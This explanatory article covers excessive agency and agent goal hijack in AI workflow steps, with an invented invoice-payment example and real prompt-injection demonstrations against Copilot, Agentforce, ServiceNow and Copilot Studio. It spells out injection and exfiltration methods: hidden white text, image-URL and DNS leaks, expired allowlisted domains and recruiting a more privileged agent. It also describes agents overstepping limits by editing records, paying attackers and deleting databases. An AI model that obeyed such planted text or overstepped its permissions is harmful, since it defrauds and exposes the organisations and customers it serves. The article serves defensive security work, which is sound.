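# Excessive agency and goal hijack in the AI steps of business workflows

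## AI steps in a workflow and why outside text can redirect them

Excessive agency and agent goal hijack are two categories of security threat to business workflows that hand part of their work to an AI model. Excessive agency means that an AI step has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so a bad output can do damage. Agent goal hijack is an attack that changes an AI step's goal through text the step reads. Both names come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the older category, which OWASP (2026) now ranks third among the risks to applications built on language models. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced agent goal hijack in December 2025.

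### How a workflow runs

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) adopts the textbook definition of a business process as a set of activities that together achieve a business goal. A workflow is a defined sequence of automated steps that carries out such a process. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two platforms on which organisations build workflows: GitHub Actions, which serves software projects, and n8n, which connects business applications. Workflows on both platforms have much the same parts. A trigger, such as an arriving email or a submitted form, starts the run. Each step then passes its output to the next. Branches set conditions so that, for example, only messages with an attachment go on to the step that opens attachments. The platform also stores credentials, the passwords and access tokens that the steps use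 to log in to the mail server, the database or the accounting system. The person whose email starts the run has none of these credentials, but the workflow uses them when it processes that email.

Office automation before language models followed fixed rules. The best-known kind is robotic process automation, and Vu and colleagues put the failure rate of first projects at 30 to 50%. One practitioner they interviewed complained that it helps only where a process is stable and clearly structured. Handling supplier invoices doesn't fit that description because every supplier lays them out differently, but a language model can deal with the variety.

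The example used throughout is an invented firm that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month by email. An AI step reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order (the firm's own record of what it ordered and at what price) and prepares payment to the bank account in the supplier's record. As first installed, the step runs under an account that can read the whole mailbox, send mail, read and edit supplier records, read purchase orders and create payments. Payments go out with the next bank run, and nobody looks at them first.

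### Three kinds of AI step

An AI step is any step that hands part of the work to a language model. These steps differ in how much the model's output can trigger.

A text-only step returns only text or a label. In the invoice workflow, it might return the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, and ordinary code would do the rest. But if a later branch pays every invoice labelled "approved", the step can still cause a wrong payment by mislabelling an invoice.

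A tool-calling step can do more, because the model can request that the surrounding software run a function, called a tool, such as sending an email or updating a record. The model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the details, and the software executes it and returns the result. The workflow's designer still decides where in the sequence the model can make a call, such as a single look-up of a purchase order.

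In an agentic step, the model chooses its own sequence of actions. According to OWASP, the software typically calls the model repeatedly and feeds the output of earlier calls into later ones. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation, which executes predefined tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy, in which an agent selects its actions to reach a goal. The firm's invoice step is agentic because the model has a set of tools and an instruction to process the invoice, and it chooses which tool to use next. On most days it uses them in the obvious order (purchase order, supplier record, payment), but nothing other than the model's output enforces that order.

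Vu and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, who wanted this kind of autonomy for low-risk work such as preparing data, but wanted it restricted for system changes and external communications. None of them had practical experience with such agents, so they were describing only their expectations. The invoice step would still lack the restrictions they wanted, because it can edit supplier records and write to outsiders without anyone's approval.

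### Prompt injection

A model's prompt is the text it receives. In a workflow, the software assembles the prompt from the designer's instructions and any content the run has brought in, such as the body of an email or the text of a PDF. Prompt injection is input that the model treats as instructions when the operator did not intend it to.

An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, as a customer could in a support chat. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads while it works. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, regard indirect injection as the harder case for agents with tools. It is also more likely in back-office workflows, since many of them have no chat window. Fendley and colleagues assume an attacker who has no account on the automation platform and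 cannot run, edit or approve its workflows. Such an attacker can still send emails, submit forms and update records in connected services. These are all untrusted input, meaning any content that someone outside the organisation, or without authority over the workflow, can write or alter.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A person sees an ordinary CV, but the model also receives the hidden text. The attack works even though the recruiter's AI step is text-only. Narisetty and colleagues argue that when the step has tools, injection becomes a problem of authorisation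 rather than bad content, because the result is an action such as making a transfer or deleting a record.

### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote the article because many security professionals with a background in web applications assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so if the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before the visitor's text fills the blank, so the database can treat that text only as a value.

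Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing a difference in how a database engine processes instructions and data: it carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Its prompt has no separate compartment for commands, so an equivalent of the parameterised query would have nothing to enforce. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to rank instructions above data, or mark which part of the prompt is data. David C argues that all these measures impose a distinction that the technology does not contain. They lower the risk without removing it, and if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong component. David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended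 on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

Narisetty and colleagues find the comparison more useful. They group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, all cases in which a single channel carries both commands and data. They point out that structural changes, rather than better recognition of malicious input, brought the older attacks under control. But they meet the same obstacle. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from values, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. They conclude that software outside the model must separate commands from data. The two accounts disagree about how useful the analogy is but largely agree on what a designer should do.

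Model developers use tags to label each part of a prompt as coming from the system's designer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Training is meant to give each source a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish sources by these tags. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity which tag surrounds a piece of text. The training texts were identical except for their tags, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in the tag for user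 text. Style therefore affected the probe's estimates more than the tags did, and the same pattern appeared in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most.

Measurements in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) are consistent with this account, though they cover only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The distance between its internal representations of instructions and of user text grew from about 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank through the later layers. The practical implication for designers, as stated in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), is that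 delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not form a hard security boundary.

The strongest recent models resist most attacks even though this boundary is missing. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports attack success rates of 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The rate across the 21 models in the original test was 34.9%. PromptArmor sells AI security services and chose the attacks itself, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even a 2.4% success rate is high for a step that can pay out money, because an attacker who fails with one email can send another.

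### The confused deputy and least privilege

The invoice step can become a confused deputy, an older security term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. Ordinary access control does not catch the trick. The accounting system checks whether the account requesting a payment is allowed to create payments. The invoice step's account is allowed to, so the check passes whether the request resulted from a genuine invoice or from a sentence that a stranger put in a PDF.

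Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", with no repair available. He advises designers to judge the danger by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the step's tools. With the invoice step's tools, an attacker could read the firm's correspondence, write to anyone in its name, change where its suppliers get paid, and make payments. David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, a step that is reading a supplier's invoice should not be able to edit the firm's supplier records, because the supplier cannot edit them.

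The rule is a strict variant of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access the task requires. Narisetty and colleagues trace that principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design rules. OWASP gives the example of a model that recommends products to customers. It may need to read the product table, but it does not need access to other tables or permission to insert, change or delete records. These limits belong in the database account's permissions, where the model's output cannot override them. Least privilege restricts what a bad output can lead to, but it does not prevent the bad output. The step must also keep the access its task requires, so a step that creates payments can still create a wrong one.

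### Two runs of the invoice step

A paper merchant sends a genuine invoice for £3,200. The foot of the page shows two bank accounts, the merchant's own and that of a freight company that collects delivery charges separately. The model mistakes the freight company's account for the merchant's new one. It uses the tool that edits supplier records to replace the merchant's account number, then creates the payment. The £3,200 and every later payment meant for the merchant go to the freight company until somebody complains.

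A firm receives a £90 invoice from a sender it has never dealt with. The PDF contains a paragraph in white type on a white background, worded like a note from the firm's own finance department. According to the note, one of the firm's largest suppliers has changed banks, and the account number in its record must be updated before any other work continues. The model changes the supplier's record, then returns to the £90 invoice and reports that it matches no purchase order. Anyone who checks the queue sees only a rejected invoice. Two weeks later the supplier sends a real bill for £48,000, and the firm pays the money into the attacker's account.

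The paper merchant's case is excessive agency without an attacker. OWASP's definition covers it because it applies whatever makes the model malfunction, whether a hallucination or an injection. The case of the hidden white paragraph is agent goal hijack, which *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes as an agent being "steered toward someone else's objectives". The step was supposed to process a £90 invoice, but it rewrote a different company's record. Excessive agency made the hijack expensive because the step had permission to edit supplier records, the same permission that did the damage in the merchant's case. Matching invoices to purchase orders does not require that permission. Without it, the £3,200 would have gone to the account already on file, and the attacker would have had to target another tool, perhaps the one for sending mail, which the task does not need either.

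## What the two threat categories mean and how they are ranked

### Excessive agency and its three causes

In its 2025 list, OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a language model. Those outputs include the model's requests to use tools. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes, and the invoice step had all three when it was first installed.

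Excessive functionality means that the model can call functions its task does not require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also change and delete them. Similarly, the invoice step can send mail because the connector that fetches invoices from the mailbox came with a send function. Leftover extensions also count, such as one that a developer tried out, replaced and never removed.

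Excessive permissions belong to the account that a tool uses. OWASP describes a tool for reading data whose database account can also insert, update and delete records. The invoice step's permission to edit supplier records is excessive in the same way. So is a shared, high-privilege login that can open everyone's files when the tool is meant to open only one user's. Functions and permissions often occur together, but different people may control them. The workflow's builder chooses which functions the model can call, while the accounting system's administrator decides what the account can do there.

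Excessive autonomy means the software carries out high-impact actions (costly or hard to undo) without an independent check. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. The invoice step also sends payments without an independent check.

OWASP distinguishes excessive agency from improper output handling, in which software passes on a model's output without checking it enough. For example, if the invoice workflow pasted the supplier's name from the model's output straight into a database command, it would be open to SQL injection. The fault would be in the surrounding code and could occur even in a text-only step.

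### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency rose from eighth in OWASP's 2023 list, where it was *LLM08*, to sixth in the 2025 list. Both entries give the same three root causes, and both use the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email through an extension that can also send messages. In the 2023 version, a malicious email makes the assistant send spam. In the 2025 version, the email makes it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP also added a trigger in 2025, a compromised agent working alongside another agent.

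The current list, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026, puts excessive agency third. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, gives the full order:

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 |
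| Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Outside models, data or software contain flaws or tampering | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts what the model learns from | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a false but credible output | 9 | 7 |
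| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users extract instructions or other hidden text | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search layer that supplies documents leaks or returns poisoned text | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Software uses model output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition is the first that OWASP ranked partly on recorded incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Invicti, 2026), a security company's account that quotes the OWASP document at length, explains that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the other three quarters.

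Excessive agency ranked high on both measures. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Invicti makes the same claim, but also describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. Either way, the rise of excessive agency had support outside the vote. But the people explaining that rise have a commercial interest. Constantin points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, another security company.

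The incident data provides little evidence of how common excessive agency is in workflows that companies build for themselves, because public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software that many organisations use. If one firm gives its invoice step an account with more permissions than it needs and loses money as a result, the loss will probably never appear in those databases.

### The missing prompt injection incidents

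Prompt injection would have fallen off the list if OWASP had ranked the risks by incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect". On this account, the count is low because of spending on protection, and it understates the danger.

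The explanation is plausible, and the FrontierBreach results give it some support, because the strongest recent models resisted far more attacks than the models in the original test did on average. But the same results are also a problem for OWASP, because if a typical model gave way about a third of the time, frequent attacks should have produced many incidents. Incidents could equally be scarce because few attackers tried, or because victims did not notice or report them.

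If defences lower the recorded count for one risk, they should also lower it for other risks that companies work hard to prevent. Firms protected confidential data long before they used language models, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the record match closely for sensitive information disclosure. OWASP would need to explain why spending on defences lowers the count for one risk but leaves the count for the other in line with the vote.

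The way incidents are classified could explain the gap even if defences played no part. When a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward private messages, the cause is prompt injection, the result is disclosure, and excessive agency connects the two. A diagram in the 2026 document makes a similar division. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes it as arranging the ten risks in rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle, and impacts at the centre. If the people sorting the incidents tended to file each one under its result, they would have recorded few injections however many there were.

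The weighting also makes prompt injection's first place hard to explain. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, so the weighted average of its ranks is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second on both measures would score 2 and rank higher. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, perhaps vote totals in which a large lead counts for more, or adjusted the order by judgement. Invicti gives the defence effect as the main reason prompt injection kept first place, which would fit an adjustment. Either way, its position rests mostly on expert opinion. Controlled tests are better evidence of how often injection works, because the testers know how many attacks they made.

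Misinformation ranked the other way round, near the bottom of the practitioners' vote but near the top of the incident record. OWASP explains, as quoted by Invicti, that when a model's output drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The paper merchant's £3,200 went astray this way, with no attacker involved. A firm that prepared only for the risks practitioners ranked highest would check PDFs for hidden paragraphs but might overlook a freight company's account number at the foot of a genuine invoice.

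### Agent goal hijack

OWASP's two lists divide the subject by the model's role. The list for language model applications covers a model that is a component of an application. The agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the project had already addressed excessive agency but wanted to examine agent security in more depth. Respan, a software vendor, observes that many real incidents fall on the line between the lists, and OWASP advises people to read both. Both lists apply to the invoice step because it is one component of a payment workflow and also chooses its own actions.

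Agent goal hijack (ASI01) is the first entry in the agentic list. Sotiropoulos defines it as an attack that manipulates an agent's natural-language input to alter its intended goals. The attacker hides a new goal in a PDF, an email, a document that the agent retrieves or the output of another agent. Because agents treat text as a statement of intent, a small planted instruction can "flip the entire plan". In his example, a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an agent asked to summarise an email thread instead sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider.

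Prompt injection is the usual means of a goal hijack, but the two terms are not interchangeable. An injected sentence that makes the invoice step write its report in French changes the model's behaviour but not its goal. The candidate who hid an instruction in a CV also used prompt injection, but against a text-only step, which has a task but no plan of action to redirect. OWASP also lists memory poisoning separately, as ASI06, although false information stored in an agent's memory can steer the agent toward an attacker's purpose weeks later.

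The category's forerunner is the goal-manipulation entry in an earlier taxonomy, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), which the project later updated alongside the agentic list. Fidelis Security, another vendor, counts 17 threat types in the taxonomy and describes the agentic list as the fast-access version. The taxonomy derives its threats from the parts of an agent, such as its memory, its tools and the identities it uses to log in, so it helps someone who is examining a system component by component. The shorter agentic list helps a team decide what to examine first.

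The name "Agent Goal Hijack" took time to become standard. One slide in Sotiropoulos's January 2026 deck lists ASI01 as "Agent Behavior Hijack", while others use "Agent Goal Hijack". NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01)* also lists the names "objective manipulation" and "instruction hijacking", and warns that definitions vary between vendors.

### Where the agentic list puts excessive agency

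The agentic list has no entry for excessive agency. Its content reappears in two other entries and in a general principle.

Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) is closest to excessive functionality. OWASP relates tool misuse to excessive agency in its taxonomy, but adds that agents bring new complexities, such as chaining tools in ways nobody planned. The combination can leak data even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool accepts the request "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its permitted email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside. It uses each tool within its permissions, and Sotiropoulos describes such sequences as remaining "in policy".

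Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) mainly concerns how an agent comes to have excessive permissions. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. When the assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private project public. No administrator granted the second agent this access, so a review of assigned permissions might miss it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI03.

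OWASP's principle of least agency addresses excessive autonomy by extending least privilege from access to freedom of action. Aikido, a security company, summarises the principle as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege would determine which accounting records the invoice step can open. Least agency also covers whether the model should choose the order of its actions and whether it should complete a payment by itself.

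Excessive functionality corresponds only loosely to tool misuse (ASI02) in the agentic list. An application has excessive functionality as soon as a developer connects an unnecessary tool, but tool misuse happens only when an agent uses a tool harmfully. The task may require that tool, so a designer could remove every unnecessary function and still have to deal with ASI02.

### A condition and an attack

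Excessive agency is a condition of a system that an assessor can find before any attack by comparing the step's tools, permissions and approvals with its task. Agent goal hijack is an attack on the system, carried out through text that the model reads. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for Android developers, relates the two by describing prompt injection as one method of exploiting a model whose abilities are too broad.

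The 2026 diagram complicates the distinction slightly by drawing excessive agency with a dashed outline. Eric notes that this is because an amplifier can also be an attacker's way in, for instance when a tool the model called earlier is itself malicious. Even then the two remain distinct, since the unnecessary tool is the condition and the attack begins when someone abuses it.

A step can therefore have either problem without the other. Both runs of the invoice step in the previous section involved excessive agency, but only the run with the hidden white paragraph also involved a hijack.

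Suppose the firm restricts the AI step's permissions. The step can read incoming invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, and it can create payments only to the bank account already on file. A clerk approves any payment above £5,000. If the white paragraph arrives again, it may still hijack the model's goal and lead it to try to change the large supplier's bank details. The attempt would fail because the model has no tool for making the change and its user account lacks permission to do so.

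A different hijack would succeed. A supplier has an order for 40 boxes of toner at £60 each but sends an invoice at £75 each. Hidden text in the invoice, worded like a note from the purchasing department, states that the firm has agreed to the new price and that the invoice counts as a match. The model creates a payment of £3,000 instead of holding the invoice, and the firm overpays by £600. An audit of permissions would find nothing wrong, because the money goes to the right supplier's account, the amount is below the clerk's limit, and the step uses only the tools its task requires.

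The trimmed step can still make mistakes that involve neither excessive agency nor a hijack. For example, a supplier emails a £900 invoice and later sends a blurred scan of it. The model misreads the invoice number on the scan and pays twice. OWASP would class this error as misinformation, because software acted on a false but credible output.

These cases show that whether an AI step has more power than it needs should be judged separately from how well it resists hijacking. Removing excess powers limits the damage from both hijacks and honest errors, but an attacker can still misuse the powers that remain. Resistance to hijacking doesn't help in a case like the paper merchant's, which involved no hijack.

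The definitions also differ on whether the toner invoice is a goal hijack. Under Sotiropoulos's wording it is, because the supplier steered the step toward the supplier's own objective. NHI Mgmt Group defines the attack as making an agent act "outside its intended scope", which would exclude this case because paying an approved supplier is within scope. The case also fits the description of tool misuse, since the payment stayed within policy. One could also argue that the goal never changed, because the model was still working to pay correct invoices and relied on a false statement about the price, as a human clerk might have done. The label doesn't affect the firm's accounts, but two testers who classify this case differently will report different hijack rates for the same system.

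### Other ways of classifying the threat

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven threats to agents in business use, the first of which is indirect prompt injection. The paper focuses mainly on workflow integrity. An agent can take a series of actions that the firm permits individually but that together change a business process in a way nobody authorised.

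Tallam argues that existing authorisation software is poorly suited to this problem because it considers one request at a time. It can determine whether an account may send an external message, but it does not normally consider whether the agent read confidential material earlier in the session, which might be a reason to refuse. In the original invoice step, for example, the account is allowed both to edit a supplier's bank details and to create a payment. A firm might accept either action alone but never want one employee to change a supplier's account number and then pay money into that account.

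This approach identifies a danger that people can miss when they apply the two OWASP categories one permission at a time. It is less helpful for finding the cause, since an attacker, a hallucination or a badly designed workflow could produce the same sequence.

"Workflow hijacking" is a looser term for similar harm. Sotiropoulos's slides list it as a possible result of both agent goal hijack and tool misuse, and also describe rogue agents (ASI10) as hijacking workflows. The term therefore describes the effect on the business process, whatever the cause. Rogue agents blur the categories further because they can depart from their purpose with or without an attacker. Sotiropoulos attributes their behaviour to repeated injections, compromised components or gradual drift.

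### Who decides how much agency a task needs

OWASP treats agency as excessive when it goes beyond what the task needs, but does not specify who describes the task. Permission to edit supplier records is excessive if the firm describes the invoice step's job as matching invoices to purchase orders, but necessary if it describes the job as handling supplier correspondence and keeping records current. A firm could therefore stop the permission from counting as excessive by rewriting one sentence of the job description, without making the step any safer.

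Responsibility is often divided as well. In a workflow, the platform's vendor decides which functions a connector contains, the builder selects the connector, and an administrator issues the account, whereas OWASP describes agency as granted by a developer. The finance manager who understands the cost of a wrong payment may have had no part in these choices.

The invoice step needs to create payments, so that function and permission are not excessive, even though they enable damaging actions. The step therefore has excessive agency only if it has too much autonomy, which depends on which payments count as high-impact. OWASP sets no threshold. The invented firm chose the £5,000 limit in the trimmed workflow, and the toner supplier's £3,000 invoice fell below it.

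Least agency also requires tasks to be "safe" and "bounded", which suggests that some tasks are unsuitable for an agent even if it has only the autonomy they require. The rule from the exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is stricter still, because it limits the model according to whose text it is reading, whatever the task needs. OWASP's test would allow the trimmed invoice step to pay a £900 bill by itself if the firm considered that sum low-impact. Under the Willison and Bista rule, another part of the workflow would have to make the payment, because the supplier who wrote the invoice could not make it.

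## How hijacks and overreach have happened in real workflows

The invoice firm is invented, but researchers have hijacked AI steps in products that thousands of companies use. The hijacks described here are demonstrations that researchers ran under test conditions. Two coding agents caused real losses by deleting live databases, but no attacker was involved in either case.

### An email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

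Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Employees ask it to summarise their recent emails or find information about a project. When someone asks a question, Copilot searches the mail and files that person can open and adds what it finds to the prompt. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as confidential files. Copilot could read all of this but could not send email, and its only output was an answer on the employee's screen.

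In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on Copilot called EchoLeak. They sent an email containing instructions for Copilot to collect confidential details and put them into a web address in its answer. When a program loads a web address, it sends the whole address to the server, including any data in it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, so the researchers worded the email like an ordinary request to its human recipient. A filter removed external links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. Because a link leaks data only when someone clicks it, the researchers used an image, which the program loads automatically. The program refused images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch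 any address it received. The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attack counts as "zero-click" because the employee clicks on nothing, though they must ask Copilot a question that brings the email into the prompt.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. It knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores estimate how much damage an attack could do.

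EchoLeak was an agent goal hijack because it turned a question about a project into a search for secrets. The label "excessive agency" fits less well. Reddy and Gujral apply it to the way Copilot combined an outsider's email with internal files, but an assistant that summarises mail has to read mail from outsiders. In the variant on Sotiropoulos's slides, Copilot sends the stolen emails itself, which the real Copilot could not do.

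Showing Copilot's answers as plain text, without images or working links, would have stopped the data from getting out. Willison argues for this kind of remedy. He calls a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta", and he thinks the way out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. He considers a filter that stops 99% of attacks inadequate, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

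Designers can easily overlook a route by which data can leave. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find sensitive messages in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. Limiting the agent to plain-text answers would not have stopped the leak, because the agent could open web pages itself. The attack worked in all of the researchers' repeated tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it.

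Copilot has since had the same problem again. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. Although the message never left the company, it could contain an external image, and opening the message could leak a link that let an outsider download the user's files. The Next Web places SearchLeak, a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search, in the same class as EchoLeak.

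### Three leaks from one sales form

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. Sales staff use these agents to process leads, the records of people who have shown interest in buying. Many leads arrive through Web-to-Lead, a feature that copies whatever a website visitor types into a form straight into the company's records. An agent processing a lead could also look up other records and include images in its answers.

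In July 2025 the security company Noma used this combination for an attack it named ForcedLeak, which Martin (2025) describes in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. Noma first asked the agent general-knowledge questions unrelated to sales. The agent answered them, which suggested that its task had only loose limits. Noma then hid instructions in the form's description field, which it chose because the field accepts long text. When an employee made a routine request about that lead, the agent also followed the hidden instructions, looked up other leads and put their details into the address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, so anyone could buy it and collect the data.

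ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4 (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce took back the expired domain and, on 8 September 2025, began blocking agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

Strangers could still submit instructions through the public lead form. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported another attack through such a form, in which the agent returned customer data by email. A list of trusted web addresses does not block data sent by email. Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for actions triggered by email, according to Claw Times (2026), a secondary source that cites VentureBeat.

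The latest case, SalesBleed, became public on 24 September 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that researchers at Zenity Labs again planted instructions through Web-to-Lead. This time the data got past the trusted-address safeguard by leaving through DNS, the internet's system for looking up site names. A look-up can carry data inside the name. Salesforce had completed its fix on 18 August.

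Each fix mainly addressed how the data left. The agent still read text from strangers and still had access to other customers' records. If processing one lead does not require access to the others, these cases involve excessive agency as well as goal hijack. Zenity instructed the agent to retrieve company names and deal sizes, but could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

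Restricting that tool to the lead being processed would have stopped all three attack chains, because the agent would have had only the attacker's own submission to send, whatever route the attacker used to get data out. The restriction would also have prevented the agent from checking whether a new lead resembled an existing customer.

### A service-desk ticket that recruited a second agent

IT departments use the ServiceNow platform to handle support tickets. A ready-made agent in its Now Assist product summarises tickets and helps to categorise them. Anyone who can open a ticket can write the description that the agent reads. With only its own tools, this agent can do little harm, but Now Assist agents can send requests to other agents on their team, and another ready-made agent can read, create and update records.

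Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested what happens when two AI agents share a team. He created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's, and put instructions in the description of one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it called the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. No data left the company's system, so blocking outgoing traffic would not have prevented the leak. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

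The ticket attack succeeded even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. It worked because agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. In this case, an administrator had started the conversation. Under the rule from Willison's exchange with Bista, the agent would have dropped to the ticket author's permissions and could not have opened the restricted ticket.

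ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation rather than issuing a patch. According to CyberScoop, in October 2025 ServiceNow patched a separate vulnerability found through AppOmni's research, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The ticket case combines a goal hijack with excessive agency that a review of the first agent's tools would not reveal. Administrators could miss it too, because Now Assist by default groups agents deployed to the same channel into one team and lets them find each other. Costello recommends that a person approve any action that changes records or sends email, and that companies divide agents into teams by task. Separate teams alone would have stopped this attack, since the first agent would have had no more powerful agent to recruit. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, but companies can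 change how agents are grouped without it.

### A free holiday and a customer-service mailbox

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without much programming. The security company Tenable used it to build a demonstration travel agent that could create and change bookings by itself. According to SecurityBrief UK, Tenable gave the agent sample customer records, including card details, and instructed it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing anything.

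Tenable (2025) found that an agent with permission to update bookings could also change their prices. An instruction injected through a customer's message was enough to make the agent reduce a $1,000 price to $0. The prompt injection exploited excessive permissions, since changing a travel date requires access to the date field but not to the price. If the agent's account could only read the price, no message could have changed it. The agent's rule about checking identity gave no such protection because it was only part of the prompt.

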